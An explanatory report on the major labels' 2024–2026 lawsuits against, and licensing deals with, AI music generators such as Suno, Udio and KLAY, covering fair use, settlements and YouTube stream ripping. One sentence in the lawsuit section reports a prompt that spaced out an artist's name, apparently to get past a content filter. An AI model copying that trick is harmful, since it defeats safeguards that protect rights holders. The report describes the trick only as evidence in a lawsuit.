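# The major record labels' deals with AI music companies, 2024 to 2025

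## What permissions does an AI music generator need?

An AI music generator is a program that turns a typed request into a finished recording, with vocals if requested. In June 2024 the three companies that dominate recorded music, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group (the "majors"), sued Suno and Udio, two American start-ups that sell such programs. By the end of 2025 Universal and Warner had each settled with at least one of them, and all three majors had licensed another start-up, KLAY. Most of the contracts are confidential, but the issues the two sides had to negotiate are easier to work out, because they depend on how the software works and who owns what in a piece of recorded music.

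### From prompt to song

Suno released a public test version in July 2023. Udio, built by former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in April 2024. On either service, a user types a description, such as a jazz song about New York, with optional lyrics, and gets two audio files within seconds. By mid-2024, more than ten million people had made music with Suno, and its paying subscribers could put their songs on Spotify or YouTube and try to earn money from them.

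The company first has to train a model. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Suno describes the process as the major labels understood it (UMG Recordings is a Universal company and the first-named plaintiff). The company copies an enormous number of recordings, for instance by scraping websites. It removes duplicates and poor files and converts the rest to a common format. Software then divides the recordings into small units and uses them to set the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model produces audio based on what it has processed. Fine-tuning may follow. Most of these steps involve making more copies.

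In its answer to the court, Suno (2024) disputed much of the labels' account but acknowledged that its engineers had trained a neural network on tens of millions of recordings. From these, the network derived statistical patterns, such as how a drum beat differs between country and hip-hop or what shape a pop song tends to have. When a user types a prompt, the model generates new audio from those patterns rather than stitching together samples of existing recordings.

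### Recording, song and voice

One track can involve three kinds of right, and different people usually hold them.

A sound recording, or master, is one recorded performance, and a record label usually owns or controls it. The composition is the melody and lyrics, which songwriters create and music publishers usually own or administer. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020), treats these as separate works under different rules. If two bands record the same song, there are three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording.

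A recording and the song on it can have different owners, as with Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode." Universal owns the copyright in Berry's recording, but the song apparently belongs to two companies outside the Universal group, BMG Rights Management and Music Services, Inc., as Suno pointed out after the labels used it as an example. An AI company that wanted permission to train on that record would have to ask Universal about the recording and the two publishers about the song. Each major also owns a large publisher, but for a great many records, a deal with the major can't cover both the recording and the song.

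The recording copyright is also narrow, covering only the actual sounds on the record. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, a new recording that imitates those sounds does not infringe it, however close the imitation. This is why Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums when somebody else owned the originals. The copyright in the song has no such exception. If an AI track reproduced Berry's melody and words but used none of his recording, the publishers might have a good claim over the track itself while Universal's label had none.

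An AI music generator that imitates a performer's voice may also need the performer's permission. Rights over name, image, likeness and voice are distinct from copyright, and in the United States they come mostly from state law. In April 2023 an anonymous song called "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-made vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd without their knowledge, drew over fifteen million views on social media. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) opens with that episode and concludes that existing law is inadequate and Congress should pass a new one. Most states recognise some right of privacy or publicity, but in some the right does not cover a simulated voice, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues "Digital Replica" Report*. The Office did not recommend that a new law cover artistic style, so people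 and AI systems could still imitate Drake's general style of singing.

Kyncl (2024), Warner's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that anyone using a person's name, likeness or voice to train a model or to create output from it needs that person's consent.

### The fair-use question

Training involves copying recordings, and a recording's owner has the exclusive right to copy it. American law makes a large exception, fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges decide case by case whether fair use applies, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work, with more protection for creative works; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the market for the original.

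In mid-2024, nobody could say with confidence whether AI training would pass the fair use test. Music Business Worldwide noted that July, in *Warner Music notifies tech firms that they need permission*, that no US court had yet ruled on the question. If training was fair use, Suno and Udio owed the labels nothing for it, but if it was not, every recording they had copied was a separate infringement.

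A licence lets the two parties avoid this legal question. The owner agrees to the copying on stated terms, so the AI company no longer needs the defence for the music covered. The law remains unsettled for everyone else.

Suno's backers knew the company lacked that protection. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, told *Rolling Stone* that lawsuits from labels were "the risk we had to underwrite", and that he probably would not have invested if the company had started with label deals. He thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints". The labels quoted him in their complaint.

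### The letters of 2024

The majors had begun putting their refusal in writing before they sued. On 16 May 2024 Sony published a declaration that it "opts out" of any mining of its recordings and compositions for AI. *Sony lays down the gauntlet on AI* (Carman and Shaw, 2024) reports that Sony also sent letters to more than 700 AI companies and streaming platforms. Suno and Udio were among the recipients, according to the news report *Sony Music Accuses AI Developers of Copyright Violations*. Sony told the recipients it had reason to believe they might already have used its music, and asked them to confirm that they had not or to detail what they had used and how they had obtained it. Music Business Worldwide understood that Sony also wanted the streaming services to stop AI developers from scraping their libraries (*Sony Music sends letters to 700 AI, music streaming companies*).

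Warner followed in early July, about ten days after the lawsuits. The *WMG Statement Regarding AI Technologies* (2024) requires an express licence for training on any Warner recording or composition. It also covers the name, image, likeness and voice of Warner's artists and songwriters, which Sony's letter did not, as Complete Music Update's *Warner Music fires AI warning shot* (2024) noted. To use those, Warner wrote, an AI company needs a licence from Warner "and any other rights holders". This wording leaves open the possibility that the artist must also consent. Universal Music Group's undated *Reservation of Rights* makes a similar declaration for Universal's recordings and compositions.

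This paperwork was a response to a 2019 European Union directive, which lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved its rights. A label that didn't reserve its rights risked permitting the mining by default. Many in the music business disliked the arrangement. The National Music Publishers' Association, an American trade group, complained in 2023 that opt-out rules shift the burden of licensing away from the user, and that small owners could never keep up with every new AI company.

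The letters had little effect in the United States. Fair use, where it applies, does not depend on the owner's consent, so an owner cannot prevent it by objecting. A letter sent in May 2024 also could not undo the training behind a service that had launched in 2023.

### The lawsuits of June 2024

On 24 June 2024, companies from all three majors sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. The RIAA (2024), the American record labels' trade association, announced both cases the same day. The two complaints have almost the same wording and concern only sound recordings. No publisher is among the plaintiffs, and the labels made no claim over compositions or voices.

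The labels accused each start-up of copying their recordings in bulk to train its model. At that stage, they cited the songs the model generated as evidence of what it had been trained on, and did not claim that the songs themselves infringed anything.

The labels described a well-known record in a prompt, supplied the original lyrics, and compared the result with the original note by note. Suno produced 29 files in the style of "Johnny B. Goode" from Chuck Berry's lyrics and a request for 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist". One had the rhythm of the original chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Udio lists twelve files containing portions of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The prompt for one of them spelled her name with a space between every letter, presumably to get past a filter.

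The tests were uneven proof of copying. Suno replied that Spotify carries hundreds of versions of "Johnny B. Goode", so a model could have picked up the tune without processing Berry's version, and that the tune belongs to the song, which the plaintiffs did not own. That seems right, but it is a weaker answer to producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures that some producers put on their tracks. One Suno file opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP although the prompt had not mentioned him. A model would learn a tag like that from particular recordings, not from cover versions, though the tag does not show which label's recordings those were.

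In answers filed on 1 August 2024, Suno and Udio accepted that their training data presumably included the plaintiffs' recordings. Suno described its data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and said it had respected paywalls and passwords. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) was less specific about quantity but conceded that the data probably included many Universal recordings. Both companies told the court that the case was not a "whodunnit", which left the question of whether the copying was lawful.

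The labels asked for a court order to stop the infringement and for statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. At that maximum, damages for a thousand recordings would come to $150 million, more than the $125 million Suno had just raised. The labels described the recordings listed with their complaints as only samples.

### The two sides on fair use

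The start-ups based their defence on the idea of an intermediate copy. They argued that nobody hears the copies made in training, which exist only so that engineers can build a tool, and that the tool's output is new and lawful under section 114(b). They cited decisions that allowed Google to scan whole libraries to build a search index and a company to run student essays through a plagiarism detector. They also told the judges that no American court since the first copyright statute had held that copying of this kind infringes when the end product does not.

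The labels focused on the product. They could argue that a generated pop song is made for listening, like the records used to train the model, whereas a search index does not replace a book. They relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated substitution for the original as the central concern under the first fair use factor. Udio was reportedly making ten files a second, or 864,000 a day, and some AI tracks were already on streaming services.

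Competition alone does not decide whether a use is fair, however. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a court found fair use where a games company had copied Sega's code to sell rival games, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court reached a similar result for competing software. These precedents are awkward for the labels. Their best reply is probably under the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, because both cases were about software, whereas recorded music is the kind of creative expression copyright exists to protect.

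The labels also claimed that unlicensed training would harm them by destroying the market for selling licences to AI companies. This argument is somewhat circular, because nobody buys a licence that the law does not require, and the dispute was about whether the law required one. But the labels could point out that other AI companies had already struck deals with copyright owners, and every further licence, including those in the labels' own later deals, makes that market look more real.

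Suno and Udio also argued that the labels' real objection was to competition, and compared it with musicians' campaigns against records in the 1930s, synthesisers in the 1960s and drum machines in the 1980s. Suno accused the majors of copyright misuse, a defence that stops owners from enforcing a copyright while they are abusing it. It suggested that the labels might have agreed through the RIAA to refuse deals with AI start-ups, but offered no proof at that point and acknowledged that the facts had not fully come out. AP's *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement* (2024) had already reported a complaint by Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, that he had tried without success to explain the technology to the labels.

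The cases then ran for more than a year. The labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to obtain recordings, and the Massachusetts court has allowed that claim to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in September 2026. The labels filed a revised complaint against Udio on 6 October 2025, according to Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026). The plaintiffs in UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025) still included companies from all three majors.

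## Which deals did the major labels sign in 2024 and 2025?

Universal was the first of the three majors to settle with Udio, on 29 October 2025. Over the next four weeks, Warner settled with both Udio and Suno, and all three majors licensed their music to KLAY, which did not yet have a product on the market. Most public information about these deals comes from the companies' announcements, which do not include prices or signing dates. The deals may have been signed before the dates given here.

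### Universal's early agreements

Universal had been dealing with AI companies since at least 2023, when it joined YouTube in an "AI incubator" and formed an AI partnership with BandLab, a social platform for making music. Universal Music Group (2025) later claimed it was the first company to sign "AI-related agreements" with at least eight partners, including TikTok and Meta. But with TikTok and Meta, Universal had pushed for protections against AI within ordinary distribution contracts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music enters into strategic partnership with AI music startup KLAY*. The list therefore doesn't show how many companies could train on Universal's music.

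On 18 June 2024, six days before the labels sued Suno and Udio, Universal announced an agreement with SoundLabs, a company led by the electronic musician BT. Its product, MicDrop, is a plug-in (a program that runs inside recording software) that changes one voice into another in real time. Universal's artists could use it to build models of their voices from their own voice data, and would own the models and have approval over the output. The public would have no access to these models, the companies said in Record of the Day's *SoundLabs and Universal Music Group announce strategic agreement*. The announcement gave SoundLabs no licence to Universal's catalogue. Chris Horton, a Universal executive, suggested in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music artists get access to AI voice cloning tool* that singers might perform in languages they don't speak or record duets with their younger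 selves. The first release, a Spanish version of Brenda Lee's "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree", came out that October.

Universal's first agreement with KLAY, a Los Angeles start-up still working in secret, followed on 28 October 2024. The two companies said they would collaborate on an "ethical" foundation model for music, a large model on which KLAY could build several products. According to Music Connection's *Universal Music Group Enters Into a Strategic Collaboration*, KLAY promised to attribute outputs accurately, by identifying whose music influenced them, and not to compete with artists' catalogues on existing music services. It also expected to launch something within months.

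That announcement does not mention a licence to any recording or song. In November 2025 Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called the 2024 agreement a "strategic collaboration framework agreement" and distinguished it from the "commercial license" that Universal had just reached with KLAY (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*). The 2024 agreement was probably a promise to work together, with permission to train left for later.

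### Four weeks in autumn 2025

Late on 29 October, Universal announced that it had settled its lawsuit against Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. (The press release is dated 30 October, so some accounts give that date.) The *Financial Times* had reported earlier in the month that Universal and Warner were close to deals with AI companies, but the lawsuit had continued. On 24 October the labels' lawyers told the court that Udio's latest argument, about downloading from YouTube, contained "fatal flaws". The settlement was "compensatory", which presumably means that Udio paid. Universal also licensed its recordings and its publishing company's songs for a new subscription service, due in 2026, where users could customise, stream and share music. Until then, Udio's existing service would continue as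 a walled garden, with users' songs kept inside it.

**Universal and Stability AI, 30 October.** Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, also makes audio models. Stability AI (2025) described the deal as an alliance to study what artists need and then develop professional tools for them. The companies did not name a product or give a launch date. *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, by the law firm Manatt, notes that Universal had no lawsuit pending against Stability AI.

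**Warner and Stability AI, 19 November.** Warner's agreement was much the same as Universal's. Stability AI (2025) promised "professional-grade tools" for artists, songwriters and producers, and the two companies planned to work directly with musicians to design them.

**Warner and Udio, 19 November.** An hour later Warner announced its settlement with Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for 'next-generation' AI music platform* (2025). The agreement covers both Warner's recordings and its publishing business. Warner Music Group (2025) described the planned service more specifically than Universal did, saying that users would make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices and compositions of artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". Warner said only that the deal "resolves" the litigation and did not mention compensation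 for the past.

On 20 November 2025, KLAY announced separate agreements with Universal, Sony, Warner and the publishing company that each of them owns. *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* (Moderelli, 2025) reports that Warner was the last to sign, the day before, and cites a Bloomberg report that KLAY was planning a streaming service on which users could remake songs in different styles. The companies released few details, according to *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (North State Journal, 2025). KLAY said it had already built a model with only licensed music, but it is unclear which music that was, since the majors had only just licensed theirs.

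**Warner and Suno, 25 November.** Warner dropped its lawsuit, and Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, retire its existing ones and restrict downloads. Suno was a much bigger business than Udio or KLAY. Less than a week before the deal, it had announced $250 million of new investment at a valuation of $2.45 billion, and annual revenue of $200 million. Warner and Suno's joint announcement (Warner Music Group, 2025) is vaguer than the Udio one about what Warner licensed. In it, the companies promise artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs, but do not state that the deal covers both recordings and publishing.

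Suno also bought Songkick, a service that helps fans find concerts, from Warner. The sale was part of the same transaction, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Suno. The announcement gives no price for Songkick. Even a published price might not reflect what Songkick was worth, because companies that settle a lawsuit, agree a licence and sell a business in one transaction can shift value from one part to another.

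| Date announced | Parties | Did it end a lawsuit? | Rights licensed, as announced | Product promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2024 | Universal, SoundLabs | No | None; artists supply their own voice data | Private voice models for Universal's artists |
| 28 October 2024 | Universal, KLAY | No | None | A music model and a new listening service |
| 29 October 2025 | Universal, Udio | Yes, for Universal | Recordings and songs | Subscription service in 2026 |
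| 30 October 2025 | Universal, Stability AI | No | None | Professional tools, no date |
| 19 November 2025 | Warner, Stability AI | No | None | Professional tools, no date |
| 19 November 2025 | Warner, Udio | Yes, for Warner | Recordings and songs; voices by opt-in | Subscription service in 2026 |
| 20 November 2025 | Universal, Sony, Warner and their publishers, KLAY | No | Recordings and songs, under separate agreements | Interactive listening service, no date |
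| 25 November 2025 | Warner, Suno | Yes, for Warner | Not itemised; names, voices and compositions by opt-in | New licensed models in 2026 |

### Three kinds of deal

Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deals with Udio and Suno each combined a settlement with a licence. Both start-ups already had a running product, and they wanted each label to end its claim over their old models and let them train new ones. Udio told its users that Warner and Universal had licensed it "to train new models based on their data" and had not bought the company.

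Udio and Suno kept offering their old models after they settled. Udio still had the same three models after both of its settlements, and Suno planned to retire its older models only on 9 September 2026, more than nine months after its deal with Warner. The labels must have accepted some kind of transition, since the announcements describe one, but the terms are not public, so outsiders don't know whether the start-ups paid extra for it.

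A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. Universal and Sony continued to sue Suno after Warner settled. Warner could not license songs owned by outside publishers, and one of these, Round Hill Music, sued Suno in August 2026 for damages that it said could reach a billion dollars.

KLAY, by contrast, obtained its licences before it launched. Suno's early investor Antonio Rodriguez had said that this approach would probably have put him off. KLAY had some advantages. Its co-founder Thomas Hesse used to run Sony's global digital music business, and Universal had backed the project since 2024. With no product on the market, KLAY could also negotiate without facing a damages claim. Even so, it had spoken in October 2024 of launching within months, and thirteen months later it was still developing its service, while Suno was earning $200 million a year. Licensing may not have caused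 all of that delay. But an investor comparing the two companies in November 2025 could reasonably have concluded that launching first and settling afterwards was the better strategy, at least for a start-up that could survive the lawsuits.

The agreements with SoundLabs and Stability AI are about tools for musicians. SoundLabs offered a specific plug-in, and Universal's artists would supply the voices. The Stability AI alliances are much less definite, and most of what the companies announced is research into what artists want. The companies say the resulting tools will use responsibly trained models, and Universal describes them as "fully licensed", but neither label announced that Stability AI could train on its catalogue. These alliances are therefore not comparable to the licences with Udio or KLAY. Universal's 2024 agreement with KLAY was not a licence at first either, but it became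 one a year later.

### What Sony signed

Sony signed one of the autumn deals, the KLAY licence, for both its recordings and its songs. Dennis Kooker, who runs Sony Music's global digital business, called it "a beginning" and said Sony wanted to work with companies that understood the need for proper licences. Sony did not join the Stability AI alliances or settle with Suno or Udio.

Sony had still not settled with Udio in December 2026. The case keeps the title *UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs* (Udio's legal name), although Universal left it more than a year earlier. The remaining plaintiffs are Sony Music Entertainment and two of its Arista companies. On 1 December 2026 a New York judge gave Udio until 18 December to hand Sony a sample of its logs, which record what users typed and what the program generated. Sony and Udio had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative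 sample, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

Sony had widened the dispute during the year. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that in April the court let Sony pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's copy protections. Sony then asked to expand the case and, when the court refused, filed a second one, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The new suit, filed in July, concerns about 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*. That month Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, described Sony as the only major without a Udio deal.

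Sony and Universal are still suing Suno together. They filed a second suit in Boston on 18 September 2026, over 60,202 recordings, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). The suit targets v6, a set of models that Suno had released nine days earlier with Warner as a partner. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, had said that the training data for v6 included nothing from Universal or Sony. The labels argue that Suno still trained on unlicensed music indirectly, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Universal is licensing music to the other start-up it sued in 2024.

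### The deals of 2026

Smaller music companies followed Warner to Suno in 2026. BMG, owned by the German group Bertelsmann, signed first, and the French company Believe signed on 8 September, a day before v6 launched, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Brody said that data licensed from these partners was used to train the new models, which suggests that Warner's deal covered training as well as voices and compositions. On 10 September Universal announced a partnership on an AI music platform with ElevenLabs, known for synthetic voices. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, sees such agreements partly as a way to turn AI companies from defendants into paying customers. Spotify is preparing a tool for AI covers and remixes, reportedly for launch in the first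 quarter of 2027 at perhaps $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Other owners of songs chose to sue. The German society GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July, and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN filed a claim on 2 September.

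## What did the labels say they wanted from the deals?

Universal and Warner both say they want new income from AI for artists and songwriters, control over how AI companies use the music, and an end to the unlicensed models. They also say they don't want to repeat the file-sharing years. But they disagree about Suno, which Warner has licensed and Universal is still suing.

### Income, control and the memory of Napster

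In early 2026, Michael Nash explained Universal's thinking in Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026). He went back to the turn of the century, when people began sharing songs for free through Napster and similar services. Some in the industry, he joked, wondered whether they could turn the internet off. Worldwide revenue fell by half. Nash said that Sir Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, concludes that opposing a new technology is futile and even counterproductive.

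Universal did not want to license every company that asked. Its executive Michael Nash calls the strategy "defense into offense", meaning that Universal first asserts its rights, in court if necessary, and then works out a business deal. He said Suno and Udio had copied its catalogue without seeking consent or offering any way to pay artists. He told an AI conference in San Francisco that defending Universal's rights helps to organise a marketplace for "ethical entrepreneurs", as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at ‘false narrative of artist replacement’* reports.

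Udio fitted the plan because it was willing to become a different business. Nash credits Andrew Sanchez, its co-founder and chief executive, with coming to Universal quickly and offering to make that change. They discussed about five ideas early on and kept one, a service that would let devoted fans personalise music by artists they already like. Nash conceded that some of the inspiration came from the lawsuit.

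Kyncl puts more weight on the money. In a September 2026 note to Warner's staff, published in part in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, he described Suno's v6 models as the first chance for Warner's artists and songwriters to earn from people making music as well as listening to it. He wrote that they would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, and that this income would grow as Spotify, Udio, KLAY and others launched their own services. Who should share in the money is already in dispute. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

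Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* says the outlet "hears" that Warner also received equity in Suno as part of the agreement. If so, Warner gains when Suno's value rises, regardless of what its artists earn from subscriptions.

Both companies also want to stop AI music from reducing existing streaming income. Streaming services generally pay rights owners from a common pool, so a payment for an AI-generated track leaves less for everyone else. In early 2024 Universal pulled its catalogue from TikTok for about three months. Nash says one reason was that TikTok proposed paying for AI-generated music on the same basis as artists' recordings. Kyncl worries about a mass of average AI music that people play in the background, and says Warner's talks with streaming services concentrate on it. He is not much troubled by the AI songs that have reached the lower end of the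 charts. A deal with Suno or Udio can protect streaming income only indirectly, because the streaming services decide what they pay for.

Sony has said less about what it wanted. Dennis Kooker said of the KLAY deal that Sony wanted partners who understood the need for proper licences, which is more a condition than an aim. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports that when Sony sued Udio for the second time, in July 2026, it argued that the start-up's "belated embrace of licensing" only underlined how unlawful the earlier copying had been. Sony was using other companies' deals as evidence for its own claim. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, likewise pointed to existing markets for AI training licences in a brief against OpenAI.

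### What each side could lose

The threat of statutory damages gave the labels leverage in negotiations. The original complaint against Suno covered 560 recordings, which came to $84 million at the maximum of $150,000 each. Suno could have survived that, since it had just raised $250 million when it settled with Warner. But once the labels gained access to Suno's training data, they ran it through Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their sound, and in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 more recordings. That raised the theoretical maximum above $9 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. The following month, investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion.

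That figure is the maximum and assumes wilful infringement. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which it says would let the court award as little as $200 a recording. That would come to about $12 million for the 61,026 recordings. The range was so wide that neither side could reliably estimate the damages, which gave both some reason to settle.

A lawsuit over books showed that an AI company could win the argument about training and still pay a large sum because of where it got the material. A group of authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in California, found that training Claude on books was fair use, but he did not extend that protection to the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded. Anthropic settled on 5 September for $1.5 billion (Contreras, 2026).

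On 19 September, within two weeks of Anthropic's $1.5 billion book piracy settlement, the labels filed an amended complaint accusing Suno of ripping its training music from YouTube. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic’s $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* links the complaint to that settlement. Universal settled with Udio less than six weeks after the complaint. The sequence suggests that Anthropic's payment put pressure on Udio too, although Nash attributes the Udio settlement to Sanchez's initiative.

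In the same ruling, Alsup called training on books "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it gave the copied material a new purpose, which counts heavily towards fair use. If Suno won on that ground, AI companies would have much less reason to buy licences from the labels.

In the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he described how copyright owners could win later ones. He wrote that unlicensed training would be unlawful in most cases because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, an effect lawyers call market dilution. Meta won because the authors suing it had offered no usable evidence of dilution. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) quotes Chhabria as saying that any such evidence would have sent the issue to a jury.

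Dilution probably suits music better than books, since people play a Suno song instead of another song. The argument is still risky, because Chhabria's remarks do not bind other judges and, according to the National Law Review, the US Copyright Office described the theory as "uncharted territory". Nash may have made the argument harder by telling the San Francisco conference that an explosion of AI-made content "doesn't have a market" and that "there's no audience for that". Suno's lawyers could reasonably ask how music without an audience takes listeners from Universal's artists. Universal's best answer might be Kyncl's, that background listening can take money from the royalty pool even if few people choose the music.

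On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, and American law on AI training was still unsettled in early November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

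A closer precedent may come from California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing in October the judge seemed open to treating AI "mash-up" lyrics as fair use. By 30 October the judge had called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No American court has yet decided whether training a music generator is fair use.

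### Universal and Sony against Suno

Warner's exit left Universal and Sony as the plaintiffs in Boston, and much of the argument since then has been about YouTube. The site hides the address of each video's file behind what the labels call a "rolling cipher". Free programs such as YT-DLP can save the file anyway, a practice known as stream ripping. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, with damages of up to $2,500 for each act. The labels might win a claim under the Act even if the training were fair use. Suno's lawyers called the claim "a gambit" to evade the fair-use doctrine.

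Suno also argued that the Act covers controls on access, not copying, and that anybody can watch a YouTube video. On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the claim go ahead but left that dispute for later. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that he wanted evidence of how the cipher and the tools work, and thought the tools might reach the files by authorised means.

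On 1 September Suno formally admitted that it had used YT-DLP to obtain YouTube audio for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Suno had told the labels about the downloads in May 2025, so the admission told them little new, but they no longer have to prove the downloads happened. In 2024 Suno had mentioned only the open internet and said that it respected paywalls and passwords. Ordinary YouTube videos have neither, so that account can be consistent with the admission.

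Suno still denies that the downloading was unlawful and says the labels lack standing to sue over it. The admission could still hurt Suno beyond this claim. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the ripping allegations may help the labels defeat the fair-use defence as a whole.

In his other order of 18 August, Saylor refused to let the labels add the 61,026 recordings, because the extra works would complicate and delay a case whose main issue, fair use, he hoped to decide soon. But he noted that they could sue separately, and a month later they sued over 60,202 recordings. They said they had listed only 560 in 2024 because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

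The second suit also went to Saylor. Suno answered it on 20 October with the same YouTube admission and defences, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Ten days later, the company asked Saylor to pause the second case until he ruled on fair use in the first.

That ruling is some way off. In October 2025 Saylor gave the two sides until 19 June 2026 to file the motions that could decide the case, according to *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v. Suno* (2025), from the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The same blog's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 8 January 2027. It later moved to 9 April. On 30 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Saylor moved it again to 22 June 2027, by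 which time the labels will have been in court with Suno for three years.

### Sony against Udio

Sony's New York case has taken a similar course. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the YouTube claim proceed in April 2026, and Udio later acknowledged using YT-DLP to gather some of its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio’s ‘confidential’ data*. Both sides expect to ask for a ruling on fair use.

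The original case still covers only 333 recordings. Sony's second suit covers 30,117, which Sony says are a small portion of the hundreds of thousands it identified in Udio's training data. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) puts the possible damages at more than $4.5 billion. Udio has signed licences with Universal, Warner, the publisher Kobalt, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels.

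### GEMA's victory in Munich

Suno has already lost one case, which GEMA brought in January 2025 over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA tested the model by entering each song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, without instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The court found the original songs recognisable in Suno's output. GEMA ran its prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the closest matches, so the test is good evidence that the model could reproduce these songs, but not of how often it would.

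According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), the court held on 31 July that the model had memorised the songs and that storing the model on German servers was itself copying. Suno could not rely on Europe's exception for data mining, partly because it had obtained the songs by stream ripping.

The German judges then applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that all four fair-use factors favoured the songwriters. They ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs in the United States too, and to pay damages that the court has yet to calculate. GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that no European court had previously ruled on AI training in the United States.

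American judges do not have to follow the Munich judgment, which relied heavily on outputs that resembled the songs. Universal and Sony are suing over recordings. They do not currently claim that Suno's outputs infringe those recordings, and section 114(b) would make such a claim difficult. The judgment is therefore more useful to songwriters and publishers than to the labels suing in Boston.

The Munich ruling against Suno is not final. In a statement quoted by the music distributor iMusician, Suno says the court misunderstood its technology and US law, and that it may appeal. Koda, the Danish royalty society, has a similar case against Suno, which was still undecided when Artisten's *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music* discussed the Munich ruling. BMG signed with Suno twelve days after GEMA won in Munich, in a deal that also settled Suno's past use of BMG's music. The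 two companies had probably been negotiating for some time before the judgment.

### Was Warner right to license Suno?

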